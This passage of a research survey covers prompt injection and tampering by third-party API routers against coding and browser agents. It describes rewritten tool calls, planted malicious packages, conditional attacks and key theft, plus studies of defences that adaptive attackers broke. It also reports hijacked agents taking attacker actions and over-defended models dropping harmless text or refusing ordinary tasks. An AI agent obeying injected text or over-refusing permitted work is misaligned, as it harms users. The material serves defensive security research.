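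Luo and colleagues treat their rewritten requests as an upper bound, included for comparison with rewritten replies. Rewriting requests was much less reliable in their coding tests, where it weakened the security of 55.6% of the fixes in one set of tasks and none in another. This method still relies on the model to produce the harmful output, and the model may write secure code anyway.

### Messages between agents

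Some systems divide a job among several agents, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who intercepts the messages sent to one agent in such a system. The attacker could not change the agents or the messages sent to other agents. A separate model read the intercepted messages and wrote instructions for the targeted agent, revising them as the conversation continued.

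The teams worked on biology and physics questions and on programming problems. Every agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In some tests the attacker wanted the team to refuse the task. In others the attacker wanted a specific wrong output, either an altered answer letter or an extra function that scanned the names of the user's files.

The attacks meant to cause a refusal succeeded 63.8% to 99.3% of the time, and those meant to produce a specific output succeeded 40.7% to 98.5% of the time. Much of this variation comes from how the team of agents was structured. On the biology questions, with agents built in the AutoGen framework, the attacker got the altered answer 93.1% of the time when the agents worked in a chain, each passing its output to the next. The rate fell to 43.9% when all the agents could talk to one another, probably because the others could object to an odd answer.

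That protection depended on when the targeted agent spoke. When He and colleagues intercepted messages to the third and last speaker instead of the second, the rate rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. It also depended on the attacker's wording, since the least persuasive instructions worked only 13.6% of the time. For Camel, the other framework in the study, the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figures belong to which structure, so comparisons between structures are less reliable.

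He and colleagues then attacked two existing systems that imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. In MetaGPT, the attack succeeded between 75.7% and 100% of the time, depending on the role they targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded when they targeted the chief executive or the chief product officer, but succeeded between 45.4% and 69.3% of the time when they targeted the chief technology officer or the programmer. He and colleagues attribute ChatDev's greater resistance to the fixed goals and outputs it sets for each phase of the work. MetaGPT passes work from one agent to the next without checking or correcting it.

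The percentages were measured on GPT-4o and may not hold for newer models, but the difference between the two designs probably matters more than the model's age. A router could also carry out this kind of attack without access to the connection between the agents, because each agent's requests to its model include the messages it has received from other agents. If all the agents used the same router, its operator would have far more control than the attacker in He and colleagues' study, who could reach only one agent.

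### Replies the model never wrote

The provider's reply passes through the router on its way back to the agent, and some changes to it are also routine. *AEX* lists removing sensitive details, putting tool calls into a standard form, and joining a reply that arrived in pieces. Yao and colleagues write Y for the reply and M for the model, and require that Y = M(R_m), meaning that the user should receive what the chosen model produced from the request it received. A genuine reply to an altered request meets this condition, so a user also needs to know that R_m was in T(R_c).

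Luo and colleagues divide a reply into the text that a person reads and the fields that the agent acts on, such as a tool call and its arguments. Over a direct connection, the agent can reasonably assume that the model wrote those fields, because nothing else on the path could have. Agents make the same assumption when they use a router.

Replacing a tool call in the model's reply is tampering, not prompt injection, because the model may have produced a correct call. A router can also add a call to a reply in which the model refused to act.

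*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested this with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The researchers wrote 400 malicious changes, which ranged from replacing the whole reply to subtler alterations. Without extra protection, all four agents had a defence success rate of 0% against every kind of change. The agents have no means of checking where a tool call came from, which helps explain the result. The result is not evidence that any of the agents or their models is safer than another, because the attack did not test the models' judgement.

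Liu and colleagues sort what a malicious router can do into four attack classes, two of which are variants of payload injection:

- **Payload injection.** The router rewrites a tool call after it leaves the provider. The tool's name and the format of the call stay the same, so the agent accepts it.
- **Dependency-targeted injection.** This variant changes which software package the agent installs. The harmful package may remain on the machine and affect later sessions.
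- **Conditional delivery.** This variant alters tool calls only when certain conditions are met.
- **Secret exfiltration.** The router changes nothing and keeps copies of any passwords, keys or other secrets that pass through it.

None of the four covers a rewritten request. The scheme suits coding agents, whose tool calls can do immediate damage, but it leaves out the deleted instructions and added recommendations that Yao and colleagues worry about. Secret exfiltration differs from everything else in this section because it can happen while both R_m = R_c and Y = M(R_m) hold, so even a perfect check for changes would not reveal it.

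Liu and colleagues tested whether agents would accept altered calls by building a research proxy and running 1,000 requests per attack through each of four agent frameworks, including Claude Code and Codex. The altered calls arrived in a valid format in 100% of cases for plain payload injection and 99.6% for the dependency-targeted variant. Crosley explains that these figures measure whether the format was acceptable, not whether the commands ran. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped them.

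Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that when a request passes through several routers, one compromised router can change a tool call without the others detecting it. Each of the other routers receives a well-formed message from its neighbour and passes it on.

### Insecure fixes that pass their tests

A programmer who asks an agent to fix a failing test will probably judge the work by whether the test passes. Luo and colleagues studied changes that don't affect whether it passes. They used real bug reports from Django, a widely used framework for building websites, taken from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They added a security check to each repair that a developer relying on the public tests would not see. The relay then changed one part of the model's reply to put a security weakness in the patch.

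The relay could reliably make such a change in 12 of the 18 Django issues. Across five models, the hidden check failed in 69.0% of runs on those 12 issues when the relay interfered. Without interference, it failed in 10.5% of runs, because models sometimes write insecure code unprompted.

In their introduction, Luo and colleagues describe the 69.0% as cases in which the public tests still passed, but their results do not quite support that. The patches passed the public tests in only 51.7% of the same runs, so both things happened together in between 20.7% and 51.7% of runs. Honest patches passed about 60% of the time, so the change did little harm to the test results that developers rely on. The sample is small, at about 60 runs, and leaves out the six issues where the method did not work reliably.

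A larger test gave each model 100 problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems. Of the solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% had weakened security. The rate was 72.6% across all the problems, including those the models failed to solve. The table compares the two kinds of rewriting with ordinary prompt injection.

| Test | What the figures count | No attack | Prompt injection | Rewritten request | Rewritten reply |
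|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Runs that defeated the security check | 10.5% | 21.6% | 55.6% | 69.0% |
| APPS | Passing solutions with weakened security | 0% | 16.6% | 0% | 99.7% |
| ASB | Tasks in which the agent took the attacker's action | – | 42.6% direct, 28.1% indirect | 98.9% | 89.1% |

The ASB row shows that the problem extends beyond coding. Luo and colleagues caution that the 89.1% and the 42.6% are not directly comparable, because only prompt injection depends on the model following the attacker's instructions. The gap shows that protections that work reasonably well against prompt injection do not protect the reply. It does not measure which attack a real adversary would find easier, since rewriting a reply requires a position on the path, while anyone can post on a public issue page.

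On AgentDojo, the rewritten replies redirected the agent in 72.5% of cases, and the agent still completed about half of the users' tasks. A user who got the expected result would have less reason to check what else the agent did.

Luo and colleagues also traced one case through Claude Code, in which the agent had to make a small repair to how Django prepares text for a web page. The model replied with a correct fix, but the relay changed one line so that the page would no longer neutralise hostile text from visitors. Claude Code applied the altered fix, the tests passed, and the agent reported that the fix was verified. This happened with all five models. In their wider tests, inspecting the replies' content did not reliably reveal the change.

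### How a changed reply returns to the model

An agent adds each reply to the conversation before sending the next request. If the router has changed a tool call, the agent stores the changed version, runs it and stores the result. The next request contains both, so the model reads an assistant message in which it appears to have requested a command it never wrote, followed by a tool result showing that the command ran.

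Tampering with a reply therefore also alters the model's input one step later, when the agent itself sends the false message as part of R_c. The router can forward that request unchanged, so comparing R_c with R_m will show no difference.

The model might notice that the command makes no sense and try to undo it, or it might treat the command as its own earlier decision and build on it. The command has already run by then, so the model can at most limit the damage.

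In the programmer's job, suppose the discussion on the issue page correctly recommends upgrading a certain library. The router changes the request by adding a system message that favours a different library, and the model asks the agent to install that one instead. The reply is genuine, but the agent's stored conversation lacks the added system message, so it shows the model making an odd choice for no visible reason. The model's request to install the library stays in the stored conversation, and the agent sends it back to the model in every later round.

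A router can also change the reply, replacing the correct library in the model's output with the wrong one, which the agent then installs. The stored conversation again makes it look as if the model picked the wrong library, although this time its original output was correct.

The programmer would probably blame the model in both cases. Yao and colleagues observe that users cannot distinguish a router's misconduct from a model's ordinary errors, so misconduct poses less risk to the router's reputation. The provider's records could show which had happened, because they would contain either the added system message or a reply different from the one the programmer received. But when a router uses its own account with the provider, the router's operator is the customer, and the programmer may have no right to see those records. The signing scheme that Luo and colleagues propose would let the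 provider check the request and the programmer's machine check the reply before the agent acts on it.

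## What tests of commercial routers have found

A programmer can't compare a router's reply with what the model wrote, but researchers can send a router carefully chosen requests and examine the replies. Two groups published such tests in 2026, with seemingly contradictory results. In April, Liu and colleagues reported that nine of 428 routers had inserted malicious code into tool calls. In November, Wu and colleagues reported no confirmed insertion in 3,332 replies from 20 routers.

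### 428 routers, most of them free

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao, on Xianyu (a Chinese second-hand marketplace) and from shops hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities. According to Crosley, the researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it on tasks involving shell commands, package installations and file edits. A sandbox executed every returned tool call and recorded unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classified the rewriting as harmless, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

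The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if a tool call came back as a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They also passed bait through the routers, namely keys to their own Amazon cloud account and Ethereum wallet. If anyone later used a key, someone must have copied it from the traffic.

| Finding | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in tool calls | 1 | 8 |
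| Malicious code only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Later use of a planted Amazon key | 0 | 17 |
| Theft from the planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The theft cost the researchers less than $50. The two routers in the second row are among the eight in the first.

The rates were 3.6% for paid routers (one in 28) and 2.0% for the others (eight in 400), but a single case can't show that paid routers are worse. If the 28 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the true rate among similar paid routers would be about 0.1% to 18%. The result does show that paying for access doesn't guarantee a safe router.

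Key theft was more common than rewriting in this sample, and the test probably missed other thefts, because an operator can keep a stolen key without using it. The use of a key also doesn't identify the thief, since anyone further along a chain of routers could have copied it.

The count of nine is also a minimum. One of the two conditional routers began altering tool calls only after 50 requests. The other did so only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval on Rust or Go projects. A brief check would have missed both, and Liu and colleagues warn that other routers may alter tool calls under conditions that their tests never met.

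Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers ran one of two open-source templates, New API or Sub2API. The study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. Its overall rate of 2.1% therefore describes the cheap, public end of the market and is a poor guide to the risk of using Amazon Bedrock or a company's own gateway.

### How honest routers are drawn in

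Liu and colleagues also ran two studies of how traffic from an honest router can reach an attacker. In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people then used the key for 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 traffic, including more than seven Codex sessions. At least one of those sessions contained several credentials.

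An operator who adds a leaked key to a router's pool may only want cheap capacity, but the customers' requests then run on a stranger's account. Liu and colleagues could not always tell whether an operator had done this, because an unrelated person might have used the key directly, or a router further along a chain might have obtained it.

The second study used the decoy relays that ended up carrying other people's Codex sessions. The researchers ran them on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. Help Net Security reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, but Crosley adds that the researchers attribute these to a mixture of scanning and reuse, so they don't amount to 40,000 targeted attacks. The traffic that followed, about 13 gigabytes of prompts and replies from 398 projects or machines, is better evidence. Neither study shows how many honest routers are affected,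 because the researchers counted sessions and tokens, not the routers that sent them.

### Twenty routers and no confirmed injection

Wu and colleagues tested services that a developer in the United States might find through an ordinary search. They looked for services by asking four chatbots for recommendations, checking community lists and searching the web. For most of the sample, they required public prices, an English interface, payment by card or PayPal, and a minimum deposit of no more than $15. Ten of the 20 services charged less than the official price for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, nine charged about the same, and one charged more.

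The researchers tested for injected content by sending requests for code and installation advice. They planned 50 requests for each combination of router and model, and repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Software screened the replies for misspelled package names, unexpected web addresses, harmful commands and encoded content. It flagged 91 replies from the routers, all of which the researchers judged harmless. Some contained ordinary packages that suited the task, and others were flagged by mistake.

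Wu and colleagues calculate, with 95% confidence and assuming independent replies, that at most 0.09% of such replies would have contained an injection they could confirm. This figure can't be compared with the 2.1% in the earlier study, because that was a share of routers, not replies. Each router supplied about 167 of the screened replies on average, so a router that altered one reply in a thousand would have had about an 85% chance of having no altered replies in the sample.

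In the first round, four routers returned a total of 30 tool calls although the request had explicitly disabled them. One router returned 24 of these. The calls were to a dummy tool that the researchers had declared but never meant the model to use. A fifth router returned two calls to a web search tool that the request had not offered. The official services returned no tool calls.

These calls could come from tampering, a supplier ignoring the setting, or a router's error in converting between formats. They had disappeared by the second round. Wu and colleagues recommend that the agent itself reject any call the request did not permit, which works whatever the cause.

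### Thousands of extra input tokens

Five routers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. On one question, the official service counted 36 tokens, while three routers counted 4,416 to 4,418. All three listed 4,224 of those tokens as cached, meaning the provider had recently processed the same text at the start of another request.

Hidden text would explain this pattern well. If a router put the same long system prompt in front of every request, the provider would count its tokens each time and soon cache it. The largest surplus, about 59,500 tokens, came from a router whose replies suggested that it wrapped each request in the instructions of a coding product. In Yao and colleagues' terms, R_m would differ from R_c in every request, and the model would be following instructions that the programmer had never seen. Those instructions might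 be harmless, and the router might even have disclosed them.

Altered accounting would also explain the figures. The token count is a field in the reply, so the router can write any number there, including a plausible number of cached tokens. Three routers also reported fewer tokens than the official service for some requests, which suggests that they count differently or removed some text.

The researchers could see the request they sent, the reply and sometimes the account balance, but not the text that the router forwarded. The model's remarks are also unreliable evidence. One reply mentioned an instruction not to search the web. The researchers noted that their own software had sent this instruction, although it had at first looked like a trace of a hidden prompt.

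Six routers let customers check their balance automatically, and all six charged exactly the advertised price for the tokens they reported, to the cent. One of the six had reported a large surplus of tokens, so its customers were paying for the extra tokens, and checking only the price per token would not have revealed this. Four other routers also reported large surpluses, but it is unknown whether they charged for them.

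### Whether the advertised model is answering

Wu and colleagues also asked each router 25 factual and reasoning questions per model, repeating each question five times. They chose questions that the official model usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. In the first round, seven of the ten low-priced routers gave significantly different results from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. With so few routers, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Six routers differed in both rounds.

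The largest gap was at a low-priced router, where the model sold as Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official model. A router that charged the official price for Astra did as well as the official service in the first round but about 25 percentage points worse in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes replied that the prize had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered correctly. Some of its traffic may have been going to an older model.

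A hidden system prompt or different settings can also lower the score, so a low score doesn't prove substitution. The test can miss substitution too. In a simulation where GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, supplied a quarter of the answers, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

If substitution does occur, a programmer who chose Opus 5 for its resistance to prompt injection could lose that protection without knowing it.

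Wu and colleagues describe two related studies. One identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models, and tested three of them for usefulness, safety and whether they supplied the model they claimed to. The other, GateScope, tested ten gateways for consistent answers, memory over several turns, billing and speed. Neither study was designed to look for altered commands.

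### Whether the two studies disagree

Suppose that 2.1% of all routers inject code, as in the sample of Liu and colleagues, and that a tester picks 20 at random. The chance of finding none that do is

(1 − 9/428)^20 ≈ 0.65

So a result of zero would be more likely than not. At the paid routers' rate of one in 28, the chance of zero is still about 48%. A result of zero in 20 is compatible with any rate up to about 14%, since at that rate a random sample of 20 would contain none only 5% of the time. The first-round screening results cover only 19 of the 20 services, and using 19 raises the limit to nearly 15%.

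Neither sample was random, however, and the tests differed in ways that no formula corrects for.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2026 | November 2026 |
| Sources of the routers | Mostly Chinese-language marketplaces and communities | Chatbots, community lists and English web searches |
| Price | 28 paid, 400 free | 20 paid |
| Requests | Agent tasks with tool calls, plus planted keys | Separate questions and requests for code |
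| Use of returned tool calls | Run in a sandbox | Never run |
| Routers with confirmed injection | 9 | 0 |

The difference in requests may matter most. In the November study, the model wrote commands as text for a person to read. A router that rewrites only a working agent's tool calls would not have changed those replies, and the router that acted only in unattended Rust or Go sessions would not have been triggered. Wu and colleagues say their result is compatible with attacks in agent sessions.

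The free routers supplied eight of the nine cases in April, and the November sample included no free routers. Timing may also have mattered, because services in this market changed noticeably within weeks. Opus 5 came out in July, so Wu and colleagues ran their tests at least several months later.

The studies therefore don't contradict each other. Some routers did inject code, and the best available estimate of the rate among cheap public routers is about 2%. For paid services with English websites, the studies show little more than that injection is not very common, which gives developers no good reason to assume the rate is zero.

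### Secrets planted in two million prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a much larger study, in which the industrial security company Dragos planted bait in about two million prompts to AI services to find out who reads the traffic. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) explains that each prompt, sent between July and November, carried its own web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon accounts. Any use of a link or credential therefore identified the prompt that someone had read.

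Dragos found attackers stealing data from three companies that host models. The earliest theft was in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the worst case, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys, and the attackers tested some of the keys within hours. According to *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post about the study, some stolen keys came from requests that the service had rejected before any model ran. The attackers must have been copying requests as they arrived.

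In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked for "Zero Data Retention", under which a provider promises not to routinely keep prompts and replies after processing them. This limits what the provider stores, but it can't stop an intruder from copying the data first.

*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, describes a resale marketplace where the lowest bidder handles each request. A seller could keep customers' prompts by switching on logging, without breaking into any system. The sellers whom Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. They tried to log in to a test server whose details they had found in the prompts.

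According to the same summary, an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory's systems fetched links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. On 24 November, the Chinese developer MiniMax said that its security monitoring had recorded links from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them, including links in requests marked for zero retention. It said it had switched this off on the affected routes and found no other exposure of prompts or replies to third parties. Automatic scanning is much less alarming than theft, but a customer who had asked for zero retention would reasonably object to it.

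These findings are evidence that requests were read, but not that replies were changed. A planted key can't be used to check whether a reply was genuine, and an intruder who can copy requests can't necessarily change replies. The breaches also occurred at the companies running the models, so a programmer using an honest router could still have lost every secret in a prompt.

OpenRouter responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), announcing that it had removed three providers. These are not necessarily the three that Dragos found to have been breached. OpenRouter also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, and the company notified all customers who might have been affected. It is adapting the Dragos method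 for regular use and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties.

### What no outside test can see

Regular testing with planted secrets will catch operators who steal and use those secrets, but it will miss those who store conversations without using the secrets or who read them for business information.

A test also measures only how a router treats the tester. Wu and colleagues assume that an operator may behave differently depending on the account or the prompt, or when it recognises a test. More testing narrows the possibilities, but clean replies cannot rule out malicious behaviour under conditions the tester has not met.

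The published results are of limited help in choosing a service, because Wu and colleagues anonymised all 20 routers and Dragos did not name the breached companies. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). In its announcement, OpenRouter did link to public notices from the providers Novita, Phala and Together, but said that some affected providers had published nothing.

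## Training and filters that teach models to ignore injected instructions

No test can guarantee that text from a router or website is clean, so developers also try to keep agents safe when they read hostile text. They mark outside text before the model reads it, train the model to give that text less authority, and run separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Most of these ideas date from 2024 or earlier, and developers now combine several of them.

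### Marking outside text

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, does not change the model. The agent marks the text of the issue page, for example with a pair of special delimiters, and tells the model that the marked text is data. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the programmer's request after the page, so that the last instruction the model reads comes from the programmer.

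In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) tested labeling text according to the channel it arrived through. The agent attaches a note about origin and trust to everything from a given channel, such as messages from other agents, tool results or stored memories. The labels made the models markedly better at recognizing malicious content. However, Han did not tune the attack for maximum success, so the labels may help less against an attacker who writes text with them in mind.

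### Ranking the sources

A label helps only if the model has been trained to use it. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow a ranking of roles, which they called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, state the rule precisely. Start with every reply the model could give, and go through the roles from the highest to the lowest. If some of the remaining replies satisfy a role's instructions, keep only those. If none does, ignore the instructions that conflict. With B for the replies still allowed and C for those that satisfy role i,

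B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i, if that set is not empty; otherwise B_i = B_(i−1)

If the programmer has told the agent to leave the login code alone and a comment on the issue page says to rewrite it, the agent can't do both, so the programmer's instruction takes priority. But if the comment asks for a file upload that nobody has forbidden, the instructions don't conflict, and a rule for resolving conflicts, taken literally, would allow the upload. OpenAI's Model Spec closes this gap by giving tool results no authority by default.

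Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts. In this method, the model tries out replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each task has a simple high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a blank space for a lower-ranking message. An attacker model without safety guardrails writes that message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it based on the score until it stops or reaches a fixed limit. The scorer is a short Python program because a model would be easier to fool.

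They then paid 127 people to attack the trained model, with bounties for success. The testers succeeded at 36.2% of their assigned tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one. When a second copy of the model checked each reply, the rate fell to 7.1%. These tasks mostly involved secrets and banned words, so the percentages do not measure how often an agent would leak a file. On OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents, the share of attacks resisted rose from 44% to 100%, but that test uses a fixed set of attacks. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, the share rose only from 88% to 91%.

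### Learning to prefer the safe answer

StruQ, another proposal from 2024, puts trusted instructions and outside data in separate channels of the model's input. It then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) to resist instructions in the data channel. The surrounding software has to keep outside text in that channel, and an attacker can still write text that imitates a trusted message.

*SecAlign* (2024) added examples of what the model should avoid. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, explain how to build them. Take an ordinary task, such as a request for a recipe with the word "omelette" as its data, and add an instruction from an unrelated task, such as a question about the origins of yoga. This gives the contaminated input x. The safe answer s is an omelette recipe, and the hijacked answer h is a paragraph about yoga. Training then minimises

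loss = −log σ( β log [π(s|x) / π₀(s|x)] − β log [π(h|x) / π₀(h|x)] )

Here π(s|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the safe answer, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start π and π₀ are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the safe answer, relative to its starting value, more than that of the hijacked answer. The constant β controls how closely training keeps the model to the frozen copy. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because it already shows which instruction was planted.

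*SecAlign* reported that this training cut the success rate of the strongest attack it tested to 8% on a small Llama model, without making the model less useful. Chen and colleagues found that usefulness fell sharply on larger models and agent tasks. The training examples always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in a conversation with an agent is often the user's own request. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way sometimes returned an empty reply, and it completed 15.5% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, down from 59.8% before training.

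Moving about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data raised that figure to 84.5%. Chen and colleagues also used the model's own answers as training examples, which worked better than answers from GPT-5, a stronger model with a different style. The final model followed AgentDojo's injections 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%.

### Practising against an automated attacker

Developers of commercial agents have moved from fixed examples to attackers that learn. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning to target its browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of what the agent did, including private reasoning that outsiders cannot see. The attacker revises the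 injection several times before submitting a final version.

OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the successful attacks, starting with those that still work on it, and repeats the process. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. By December 2025, all Atlas users had a model trained this way. The company gave no success rates from before and after the update.

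Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* says the training exposes Claude to injections in simulated web pages and rewards it for recognising them and refusing to comply. The company still uses human attackers because they find creative attacks that automated systems miss.

### Scanners and monitors

A classifier can check a tool result before the model acts on it. It returns a verdict or a score, and the agent's software can then block the result, remove part of it or warn the model. Several widely available detectors are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks.

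In its Chrome extension, Anthropic uses classifiers to scan all untrusted content that enters the model's context window, including hidden text and manipulated images. If a classifier detects an attack, the software adjusts Claude's behaviour. Improved versions of these safeguards helped Opus 4.5 far more than the original ones did, and Anthropic found the same pattern in three other models.

Other checks look for signs that outside text has taken control of a model:

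- **Data Sentinel** asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably redirected it.
- **MELON** runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results.

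*AlignSentinel* (2026) distinguishes between instructions that conflict with the user's request, instructions that agree with it, and text that contains no instruction. It separates the first two because a detector that flags every instruction would be useless to a programmer who wants an agent to follow a README.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested whether such defences would survive an attacker who had studied them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, chose 12 and attacked them with four methods:

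- **Gradient-based attacks** use a model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a text would bring the attacker's goal closer.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacker model on the defended system's responses.
- **Search** has a language model write variations on earlier attempts, keeps the most promising and repeats the process, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **Human attackers** competed for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part.

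The researchers picked the methods they expected to work best against each defence. The table gives the search results for the defences they tested on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two columns show the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
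| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

Training did no better. The search succeeded in 96% of scenarios against Meta-SecAlign, and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly guard against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and they failed at least 96% of the time.

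An attack counts as a success here if at least one of up to 800 tries worked. The attacker could see the agent's response and, for the detectors, a confidence score. Someone who posts a comment on the programmer's issue page gets no such feedback. The defences also made some attacks slower. The search typically needed 37 queries to find its first success against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 14 against the Llama model that Meta-SecAlign was built from.

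The attack's success also depended on the model. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget to raise these rates.

People were better attackers than the search. At least one participant succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. With spotlighting, the participants' success rate per attempt rose for four of six models. Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers, and the rise could be due to differences in who took part and how hard they tried, but the results provide no evidence that it protects models reliably.

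Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training against attacks has made models robust only when developers generated new attacks during training. OpenAI's current methods do this, but the study did not test them. It also left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the search would have failed in most scenarios.

### False alarms and dropped text

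PIGuard resisted the search better than any other defence in the table, but the agent completed barely half as many user tasks with it as without it. Part of its strength may come from flagging so much, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that a detector tuned to a practical rate of false alarms would be as robust.

Training can also make a model too cautious. Guo and colleagues included tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure. When they left these tasks out, the average safety score rose from 95.7% to 97.4%, but helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with these tasks included, users' preference scores for the trained model dropped a little.

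Defenses against injection can damage a model's work without making it refuse the task. A translation program that skips a sentence because it sounds like a command resists the injection but leaves the translation incomplete. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 tests that detect this kind of damage. In one, the user asks for a list of the universities in a document, to which someone has added a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has obeyed the injected text, one that includes Stanford in its list has treated the text as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored the text.

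None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting did well on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B obeyed 52.2% of the added lines and ignored 3.5%. With SecAlign, it obeyed 0.7% but ignored 29.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, with no added defence, obeyed 14.8% and ignored 32.3%. The added lines were harmless questions, so a model that answered one might still refuse to leak a password. Giving models more time to reason made them obey the lines less often but barely changed how often they ignored them.

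Hermon and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on how much harm a hijack does compared with a lost passage. It also depends on how rare attacks are. If one in every thousand passages that look like instructions were hostile, then at the rates above, SecAlign would cause the Llama model to drop about 500 harmless passages for every hijack it prevented. A company might accept that for an agent that can move money, but it would ruin a translation service.

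### Whether the problem can be solved

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because marking, training and detection try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a model that has none. This is a good reason to doubt that these methods can guarantee protection, but it doesn't show how often attacks will succeed.

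OpenAI wrote in the same month as David C that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the attack to scams and social engineering, which persist because the people behind them keep adapting. The prediction is as much about attackers as about models. OpenAI's own automated attacker had just found a new class of attacks on the company's product.

The evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's 2026 tests, especially the browser test, in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with safeguards in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder suggested this might amount to a solution. Anthropic claims only large gains in robustness for Opus 5, and it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5. In the coding test, an automated attacker still got past Opus 5 with safeguards in four of 40 scenarios.

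These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an attack can be impossible to rule out and still rarely work. Anthropic's results show that training and filters can make successful attacks rare. They cannot refute David C's position, because no number of failed attacks proves that the next one will fail. Nasr and colleagues also give reason for caution, since most of the 12 defences they broke had shown attack success rates near zero in earlier tests. Anthropic's tests are stronger evidence than most of those because its attackers adapted. A harder test would use an independent team with 800 queries per scenario and full knowledge of the safeguards.

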